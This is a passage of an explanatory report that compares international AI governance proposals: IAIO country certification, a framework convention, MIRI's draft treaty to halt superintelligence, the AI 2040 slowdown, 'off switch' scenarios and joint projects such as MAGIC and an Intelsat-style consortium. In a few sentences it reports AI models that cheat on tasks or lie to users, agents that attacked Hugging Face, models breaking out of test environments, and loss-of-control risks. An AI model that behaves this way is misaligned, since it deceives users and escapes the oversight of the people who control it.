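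### Certifying countries

A second 2023 proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues), gives states a commercial reason to take part. It would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) that certifies countries instead of companies. National regulators would license and supervise developers, and the IAIO would judge whether those regulators were doing their job. Governments with frontier companies might prefer this to IAEA-style inspection because fewer foreign officials would have access to the companies' trade secrets. The proposal excludes military and intelligence systems, where Trager and colleagues expect progress to be slower.

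Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can ban the airlines of those that don't. China recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. Access to large markets is valuable enough that most countries comply without ICAO needing to punish anyone.

In a hypothetical mid-sized country that hosts data centres for several AI developers, parliament has copied the international standards into law, but the regulator has six employees and has never refused a licence.

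1. **Audit.** IAIO assessors confirm that the law requires a licence for large training runs. They then examine results, as the FATF does when it scores countries on 11 outcomes, and discover that two developers trained large models without applying for a licence.
2. **Warning.** If the IAIO followed the FATF's practice, it would put the country on a public "grey list" and expect it to fix the problem. The country could hire the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, a service that Trager and colleagues suggest for states with little capacity of their own.
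3. **Loss of certification.** The country does nothing, and the IAIO withdraws or refuses its certificate. The IAIO cannot fine the country or close a data centre.
4. **Import bans.** Other members apply their own trade laws. They block AI products from the country, and also goods from elsewhere that depend on its AI, such as a hospital scanner whose software uses one of the unlicensed models.
5. **Export bans.** Members stop selling the country advanced chips and AI models. Its data centres can no longer expand, so developers begin to move their work to certified countries.
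6. **Return.** The country hires enough inspectors, passes a new audit and regains its access to trade.

The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. A customs officer inspecting a scanner cannot tell which model helped to run its software. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. Importers would probably have to declare which models they use, and governments would need a way to catch false declarations.

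Some members might also be tempted to keep buying from the uncertified country because its products were cheap. The proposal would therefore make the trade bans a condition of certification, so a government that ignored them would risk losing its own certificate. Somebody usually has to organise international punishment, but here it would be automatic unless governments organised to prevent it.

A small country would find these sanctions very hard to resist, but the United States would not, because it has most of the world's AI compute and many members would depend on its models. A ban on American AI could hurt those members more than it hurt American companies. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement. Certification therefore seems much more likely to bring reluctant followers into line than to restrain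 a leader that refuses to join.

### A convention first, details later

Another option is to postpone the hardest questions. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. Protocols on specific risks would follow, and a government could join the convention without accepting all of them, which would make joining easier.

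The model for an AI convention is the UN climate convention of 1992, which set no binding emissions cuts for individual countries. The Kyoto Protocol added cuts for rich countries five years later. An AI convention might establish a regular conference and a duty to exchange information, and a later protocol might require licences for large training runs. Governments could put the size threshold for those licences in a technical annex, so that they could change it without a new treaty.

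*International AI Institutions* describes Whitfield's earlier and more ambitious plan for a convention. The convention would come with a protocol containing the first enforceable rules, an authority to inspect military AI in particular, a parliamentary assembly to supervise the work, and an expert panel modelled on the IPCC. Covering military systems, which Trager and colleagues exclude, would close a large gap, but governments would have to open their most closely guarded programmes to inspectors.

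CIGI's approach is easier to start, but governments might stop after the first step. They could sign a convention and hold annual conferences without ever agreeing on a protocol that limits anyone. A deadline for the first protocol would help, although the conference could miss it.

### What Singapore and China want

Singapore's prime minister signed the Nordic call, which mentions an institution but no treaty. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, then went further. He told the General Assembly that governments should explore "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", according to The Irish Times, and compared this with the UN's approach to climate change. He also said that the world may need an institution to set common technical standards for AI. A convention would give that institution a firmer legal basis but take longer to negotiate. Common standards also have a practical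 appeal for a small trading state, since its companies would not have to choose between American and Chinese rules.

China also wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but it did not sign the call. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that countries should align their development strategies and technical standards and soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework". In the remarks The Irish Times quotes, he does not mention independent testing, inspections or capability thresholds. If "consensus-based" means that every government must agree, China or the US could block any rule it disliked. Trump has promised to oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI.

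Fu also argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and he criticised "exclusive small circles", a jab at the American-led Pax Silica. That position conflicts with any design that restricts chip exports as a sanction. Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate under the certification scheme would be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, because governments also restrict them for other reasons. China could pass every audit and still face American export controls, so it would have little reason to accept the audits unless the United States offered something in return.

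China's position is still useful to supporters of a UN body, because a government that publicly endorses UN governance will find it harder to reject a specific proposal out of hand. But as long as the United States refuses to negotiate, China can support the UN without committing to anything, so its statements are weak evidence of what it would sign.

### Is the UN too slow?

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the Nordic call because a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. Those governments could act sooner than the UN, but their laws would do much less about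 a developer in a third country. A government can also enforce its own laws while it negotiates an agreement.

Technical standards also become outdated quickly. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of the amount of training compute above which a developer might need a licence. A cluster of 200,000 chips, the size of Colossus in early 2025, would pass that in about three and a half hours if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A treaty that fixed such a number in its main text would soon cover many models that nobody considered dangerous.

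Supporters reply that governments can create institutions quickly when they are frightened. A former chief of staff at the OECD makes this case in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, citing the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the FATF, founded in 1989. These are good evidence that governments can act quickly, but they lend little support to a UN body because both organisations began outside the UN, among small groups of mostly rich countries. Ho and colleagues likewise suggest that smaller groups may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that this may make it harder to enlist everyone else.

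The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a better answer because it is a UN agency with nearly universal membership that does not need unanimity. Its council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and countries that cannot comply must declare how their own practices differ. An AI body with similar rules could revise a threshold in months. Persuading governments to create it would take longer. In 2023, Trager and colleagues recommended that states settle the structure of the scheme they proposed within six months of a global summit. Several summits have since taken place, but no such organisation exists.

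### Who would write the standards?

Universal membership includes governments that censor their citizens and jail their critics. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is a democracy, were among the first signatories of the Nordic call. Such governments might push for a definition of "safe" AI that requires models to censor politically awkward answers. They might also use the institution to spy. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that states obtained nuclear secrets through the IAEA, and they want special safeguards to prevent the same with AI.

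The usual reply is to keep the mandate narrow. Standards would cover dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or escaping from a test environment, but not political speech. Some evidence suggests that rivals can work together on this basis. A study by von Ingersleben, cited in *International AI Institutions*, found that American and Chinese experts readily collaborate on technical AI standards, but that governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

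Voting rules can also make it harder for a bloc of authoritarian states to take over the body. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in atomic technology, and an AI body could do the same for countries with frontier developers. Trager and colleagues would add seats for countries without such developers, for technical experts and for civil society. China would almost certainly still have a permanent seat, but leaving it out would be worse for safety, since its developers are only months behind the American leaders and would then face no international standard.

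Under a narrow mandate, the body could examine whether a country's developers guard against pathogens and runaway agents, but it would have no authority over how the police use facial recognition. A government could therefore pass every audit while using AI to watch its whole population.

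## The case for an agreement to slow or halt development

A standards body would let companies keep building more capable models as long as each one passed its tests. People who want a slowdown or a halt expect those tests to be inadequate for a superintelligence, because nobody can yet show in advance that one would stay under human control. They want governments to slow or stop development until somebody can show this.

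The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide a draft treaty with commentary. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers who build superintelligence with anything like today's methods may lose control of it permanently, and everyone could die.
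2. Making such a system safe is a hard research problem, which will probably take longer to solve than companies in a race will wait.
3. No company or country can gain that time by stopping alone, because its rivals would carry on.
4. Governments can detect and prevent the work that leads to superintelligence, at a cost that is small compared with the danger.

They conclude that governments should agree to stop this work everywhere until researchers know how to do it safely.

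### Where the argument is contested

The most disputed point is whether superintelligence would escape control. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, a minority of respondents at top AI conferences (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

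The case for an agreement does not depend on certainty about the danger. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from tests of its parts and decades of operation, whereas the 10% estimate is a collection of opinions about a machine that does not exist.

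The evidence that safety research is behind is that easier problems remain unsolved. Users can still trick frontier models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to their users. Some companies hope to catch up by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, since the first systems able to do such research might be untrustworthy. That objection is hard to dismiss, because people who can't tell whether a system is honest can't easily tell whether to trust its safety advice. But the objection doesn't show that safety research would take decades.

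There is much wider agreement, including among the companies, that stopping alone is difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if they cooperated. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a short pause is possible, but during a long one it would lose customers and its place at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

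Whether governments could enforce a halt at a tolerable cost depends on what exactly they would ban.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft limits the computing power, chips and research that developers need to build such an AI.

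| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body makes an exception |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
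| A cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. The ban on training starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models but not train them much further. Earlier proposals were often looser. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a plan by Bilge would prohibit training outright only above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times the MIRI limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and set them low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

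The chip limit supports the training limit, since a cluster of sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could keep running existing models for customers. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Members would also monitor chip factories and normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

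Limits on computing power would not work for long by themselves, because better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no inspection, could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

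The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and improvements in designing or making AI chips. Officials would decide which projects may continue under supervision and which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Research on specific uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

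To enforce the research ban, governments might monitor where AI researchers work, interview them and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could feasibly track many of them. But some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and they accept that a small group with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed. American law provides a precedent. Since 1946 it has restricted information about nuclear weapons, including information that private citizens work out for themselves. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether these restrictions violate freedom of speech.

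### Who would enforce it, and for how long

The agreement would have two main bodies. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check their use and coordinate inspections, under a director-general whom the Council appoints for four years. Other countries could speak at Council meetings if invited, but could not vote. Supporters of a UN body would object to leaving the rules to two governments.

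The voting rules make it easier to stop a training run than to tighten a limit. Either government's inspector can refuse to approve a run. In an emergency, the director-general can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each member has a veto. If algorithms improved quickly and one government benefited from the outdated limit, the ban could become much weaker without anyone breaking it.

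The draft agreement leaves specific penalties to each member, but requires them to be severe enough to deter its researchers and companies from breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in America's 1946 Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, and suggest that governments explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

A country that broke the agreement, or refused to join and pursued superintelligence, would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt the work. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so members would not have to prove the country's purpose.

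The halt has no fixed length and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making an AI's aims match what people intend.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
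- A cautious development project exists, under global monitoring.

World leaders could add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". Under the plan, development continues, but the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040*, whose authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction.

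*AI 2040* proposes a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries continue towards superintelligence slowly and under scrutiny, according to Axios' *First look*. The MIRI draft would require the same companies to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP and wait. *AI 2040* predicts that safety research will benefit from the extra years while developers are still making progress, whereas MIRI doubts that anyone would recognise the last safe step before taking it.

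The plans also take opposite approaches to secrecy. MIRI would stop people from publishing research that makes general-purpose models more capable, because each improvement makes the limits easier to evade. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Openness would make it harder for one company or government to get far ahead in secret. But it would also give the best methods to anyone with unmonitored chips, so the slowdown would depend heavily on governments knowing where the chips are.

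According to the Japanese site Timewell, the paper also outlines several alternatives: sabotaging China's progress, spending part of the American lead on safety, racing at full speed, and stopping development indefinitely.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan avoids the hardest bargaining problem. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those concessions might persuade Beijing, but they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This is a serious objection to the slowdown and to MIRI's halt, since Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up the American lead.

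### Why prepare an "off switch"?

Governments can prepare for a halt before agreeing that they need one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates each for four dangers. One of these is bad lock-in, in which harmful values or an oppressive regime become extremely hard to change.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
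|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | Washington races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states slow one another by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

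An "off switch" here means the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments monitor frontier development and stop it on demand. Barnett and Scher want governments to use it eventually, because they think a halt is the most credible way to avoid extinction. They argue that even people who doubt this should want the switch, since the same tools would help against terrorism and other national security threats.

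The ratings are the authors' judgements, and both authors work at MIRI. The low scores for a halt seem to assume that governments build the switch and keep control of it, which the authors concede would be difficult. The halt's medium score for lock-in points to the risk that a repressive government could abuse the same monitoring powers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

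### The closing window

An off switch for AI development may become impossible to build if governments wait too long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to.

One problem is tracking chips, because smaller countries are buying more of them and smugglers leave few records. The risk depends on the absolute number of untracked chips. Even if governments could account for 95% of the world's supply, the remaining 5% might be enough for a dangerous training run.

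Better algorithms make each missing chip more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A hundredfold fall would take about four years at the slowest rate and about fourteen months at the fastest. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which could let them combine many small clusters that are individually legal.

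A dangerous model would be even harder to contain once someone had trained it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A developer that deleted its copies could not prove to a rival government that none remained. If the developer had already released the weights publicly, governments would have to monitor even very small clusters.

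Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially speed up AI research, because it could help build a more harmful successor. This is a problem for the MIRI draft, which lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed this because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By July 2026, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a halt that began now would have to cover some uses of existing models as well as training new ones, and inspectors would need to know much more about what people were asking the models to do.

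Barnett wants governments to take cheaper steps before deciding on a halt. They would require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and fund research on monitoring. The United States and China could also start telling each other where their main data centres are.

He concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. But because of the same uncertainty, governments could pay for a monitoring system after it had stopped being useful. Most of his measures would still be worth having, because they cost little compared with a halt and would help officials catch smugglers or investigate accidents.

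### Pacing the frontier

Many people inside the companies now support building some of these tools. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By early August it had more than 1,300 signatories (Willison, 2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published in the newsletter thezvi, welcomed it as the most important in years.

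The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask for a halt now.

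The letter is good evidence that some insiders also worry about the speed of development. It is much weaker evidence that the companies would accept a limit, because they give up almost nothing by asking a government to develop tools.

Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

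Pacing lets developers keep building more capable systems and adjust their speed as they learn about the risks. Suppose a company discovers that a model in training can break out of its test environment. Under a pacing policy, the company might spend three months improving its defences before resuming training, whereas the MIRI draft would not have allowed the training run to start.

Pacing is also easier to combine with national rivalry. Willison reports that Amodei, in a response to a July letter on open models, warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. A company with that fear has a reason to slow down only while its country is safely ahead. If a Chinese developer began to catch up, development would probably speed up just when both sides had the least time for safety work.

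Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, considers pacing welcome but insufficient. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls for licences before development and before release, and for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Aguirre also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. This halt is narrower than MIRI's, but it targets the same automated research that the employees want to be able to pace.

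### What would people give up?

A halt would delay benefits that some people cannot wait for. If a more capable general-purpose model would have found a cancer treatment five years sooner, some patients would die because of the halt. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs could be very large, because many investors have assumed that models will keep improving.

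They reply that most of today's benefits would remain. People could use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars, with exceptions to the training limit where necessary. It is less clear that officials could separate specialised research from general research. A method that helps a model reason about proteins may also help it reason about other things, so a cautious regulator would have to refuse some valuable medical projects.

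The AI Futures plan projects a much smaller sacrifice. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Semafor. According to a footnote in the plan, the average person's real wealth would increase about 200-fold during the 2030s despite the slowdown. That implies growth of roughly 70% a year, far beyond anything a large economy has sustained. The figure comes from AI Futures' own economic model and is a poor basis for estimating what a slowdown would cost.

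How long a delay is worth accepting depends mostly on how dangerous advanced AI is. Someone who thinks a halt would remove most of a 10% chance of extinction can reasonably accept decades without a new generation of models. For someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, the harm to patients who would miss out on treatments outweighs the reduction in risk.

### Would a halt reward cheating?

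A country that obeyed a halt could lose everything to one that secretly continued. The MIRI draft is meant to make secret development unlikely by tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers, including employees who have signed non-disclosure agreements. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might still have to choose between tolerating a possible secret project and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

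A government might also break the agreement openly. It would already have the chips, so it could begin a large training run before other countries had organised a response. If members destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to react. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

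Under a slowdown, a secret project would gain a smaller lead than under a complete halt, because developers who complied would keep improving their own systems. But the project would also start from more capable models and better published methods. The AI Futures plan tries to deter governments from openly leaving the deal by placing each side's newest computers where the other side could reach them, so a government that left would risk losing the machines it needed.

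### When would it end?

The conditions for ending MIRI's halt require judgements that experts may never agree on. Researchers already disagree about how difficult alignment is, and they could not test their methods on a real superintelligence without building one. Since the Executive Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could refuse to raise the limits even if most scientists thought raising them was safe. A government that was behind in AI when the halt began might have good reason to keep refusing.

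Scher and colleagues reply that a short pause might not be enough. They think five years could reduce the risk substantially, but in case the problem is as hard as they fear, they want an agreement that can last much longer and that leaders could always end early.

The AI Futures proposal sets an end date of 2040, which lets companies and investors plan. But safety research may not be finished by then, and the companies would be close to superintelligence and under strong pressure to complete it. An open-ended halt would avoid that deadline, but its supporters would have to keep winning arguments and elections, including five American presidential elections if the halt lasted twenty years, without being able to say when it would end.

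## The case for a joint international project

During a halt, every government must go without more capable AI. Supporters of a joint project propose that governments build such AI together and share its benefits. In the stricter versions, governments would also forbid anyone else to compete with the project.

The main argument for a joint project is that it could proceed slowly. A company that pauses for long may be overtaken by a rival, but an organisation with no close rival could stop for months and lose very little. Sharing the results should also reassure countries that have no frontier developer, and a government that owns part of the project has less reason to steal its models or sabotage its data centres. But sharing alone would not end the race, and some of the best-known plans would let competitors keep developing AI.

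### Three designs

People use the name "CERN for AI" for very different things. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage admits that his own definition leaves open the project's goals, its members, what companies would gain by joining and how the project would make decisions.

Three more detailed designs differ widely. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Belgian think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European research laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a shared developer modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes allowing only one advanced AI developer in the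 world.

| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models | The laboratory, which can license them | The organisation, in which members hold shares | Not specified, though members share the benefits |
| Who votes | Member countries; companies only advise | Countries, in proportion to their shares | Not specified |
| Who may use the models | Anyone at first; licensed firms or paying customers as the risks grow | Members, and other countries that give up frontier training | Members get scientific discoveries first, and perhaps general-purpose systems later |
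| What happens to private laboratories | They carry on, and can become partners | One or more build the models under contract; others need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP | They may not train models above about 10²⁴ FLOP |

The European laboratory would do more than the CERN-style safety project that Ho and colleagues proposed, since it would also build frontier models and help companies use them. The EU and its close neighbours would found it, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, roughly 1% of what companies now invest in AI over the same period. Companies would still compete to build more advanced AI. No company was trying to build a bigger particle accelerator when governments founded CERN in 1954, but an AI laboratory would start well behind several companies.

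Europe has taken only small steps towards a joint project. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in 2024 to pool resources in a research council similar to CERN, according to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024). The result so far is RAISE, a scheme to support AI in science that the Centre for Future Generations thinks could become the research part of its proposed laboratory. But the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed.

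MAGIC would end the race by law, with the same training limit as the MIRI draft and an exemption for one heavily guarded facility, perhaps in Singapore. Researchers there would first try to build provably safe systems that matched existing models, and would move on to more capable ones only if they succeeded. They would work offline, pass background checks and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by prison terms. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

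The plan for a joint project deliberately leaves aside whether governments would ever agree to it. Its lack of a voting rule is a more serious gap. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, promises "democratic oversight" of powerful AI, but nobody can judge that promise without knowing whether China, India and Luxembourg would have equal votes.

The Intelsat design has a precedent. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that led to it. It launched a satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats this as proof that governments can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. But Intelsat never had to restrain a rival superpower or an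 army, as a monopoly on AGI would. The Soviet Union was free to set up its own network, which stayed small, and armed forces launched separate satellites.

The AI version would also speed up development by funding training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, with the aim of getting far enough ahead to pause. Forethought accepts an earlier AGI in exchange for more control over how it arrives. If a competitor kept up anyway, the world would get the faster development without the pauses.

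### Could the United States force a decision?

Forethought describes its plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. They are still worth working through, because this is the only one of the three designs with enough detail to test. The shares would be as follows:

- The United States has 52%.
- The other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) have 15% between them.
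- All countries that respect the training limit share 10%.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries may vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any of these, because everyone else together has only 48%. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, assuming every share carried a vote. Support from all eight other founders would bring the total to 67%, just over two-thirds. If even one of them refused, the United States would probably need support from outside the founding group.

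The main proposal would also require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to approve any major decision. Any four allies could therefore block a decision the United States wanted.

The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out that condition, which could let the United States amend the treaty alone. Shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale and officials counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 78, exactly two-thirds. Before any points were sold, it would hold even more, 52 out of 77. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so that share would be enough. Restoring the founders' condition would fix this.

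China could join only by buying a stake. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision without help, and the founders could outvote it on everything. It would be giving up its own frontier training for a permanent minority stake in an American-led project.

The original Intelsat gave the United States even more votes, 60.1% at the start and never less than 50.5%. Important decisions also required 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States needed at least some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. Allies may therefore accept an American majority if they have some protection on the questions that matter most to them.

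### What middle powers could build

Some countries may not want to wait for American terms. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) argues that mid-sized economies will fall behind if they avoid American and Chinese models, but that relying on them lets the supplier restrict the service or raise the price. It proposes that these economies pool computers, share the expensive early stage of training and specialise in reliable AI for industries that cannot tolerate mistakes.

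The blueprint's evidence on talent is weaker than it appears. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who left Canada or France long ago for careers in California, and the blueprint relies on "calling home" some of them. On computing, Martinet and colleagues think existing and planned machines could produce a frontier model within a few years, though they say keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. Epoch AI more recently estimated that about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, spread across many countries, not all of which would join.

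*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar plan, named after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. Its public-private laboratory would train open-source models and give them away as public infrastructure, according to the Taipei Times (2025). No supplier could then cut a member off. But nobody can recall a model after releasing its weights, so this approach suits models that would do little harm in the wrong hands. Both plans are meant to make countries independent. Neither would slow the race, and each would add a competitor to it.

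So far, countries have mostly worked separately or followed Washington. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes efforts from Canada to South Korea to build "sovereign AI", systems that do not depend on American or Chinese technology. The Canadian developer Cohere agreed in April to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, but the deal creates no shared public project. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined the American-led Pax Silica and that middle powers have not built a complementary framework of their own.

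A joint laboratory might be useful even as a threat. Forethought suggests that allies who want a share in an American project could threaten to build a rival one, or to withhold equipment that American chip supplies depend on. The Netherlands could withhold such equipment almost alone, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories cannot currently replace.

### Would one project create the danger it is meant to prevent?

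By removing every competitor, a project also removes the organisations best able to resist it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme version of this risk. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it. Whoever controlled the project could then use its AI to stay in charge.

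The seriousness of this objection depends on the alternative to a joint project. A joint project would concentrate more power than several competing, regulated companies, which Forethought counts among its main reasons for hesitation. But it would concentrate less power than an American government project, because allies that feared domination would insist on checks. There is therefore good reason to prefer a joint project if one expects Washington to take over AI development anyway, but not if one thinks private competition can continue safely.

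Supporters have proposed several remedies, including splitting custody of the models. Forethought would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each of the nine founding countries a part, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. Half the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, because an ordinary model has to be unlocked before it can do any work. Soldiers who seized a data centre while a model was unlocked might capture it, unless the other founders noticed and used the kill switches before the soldiers copied the weights or disabled the switches.

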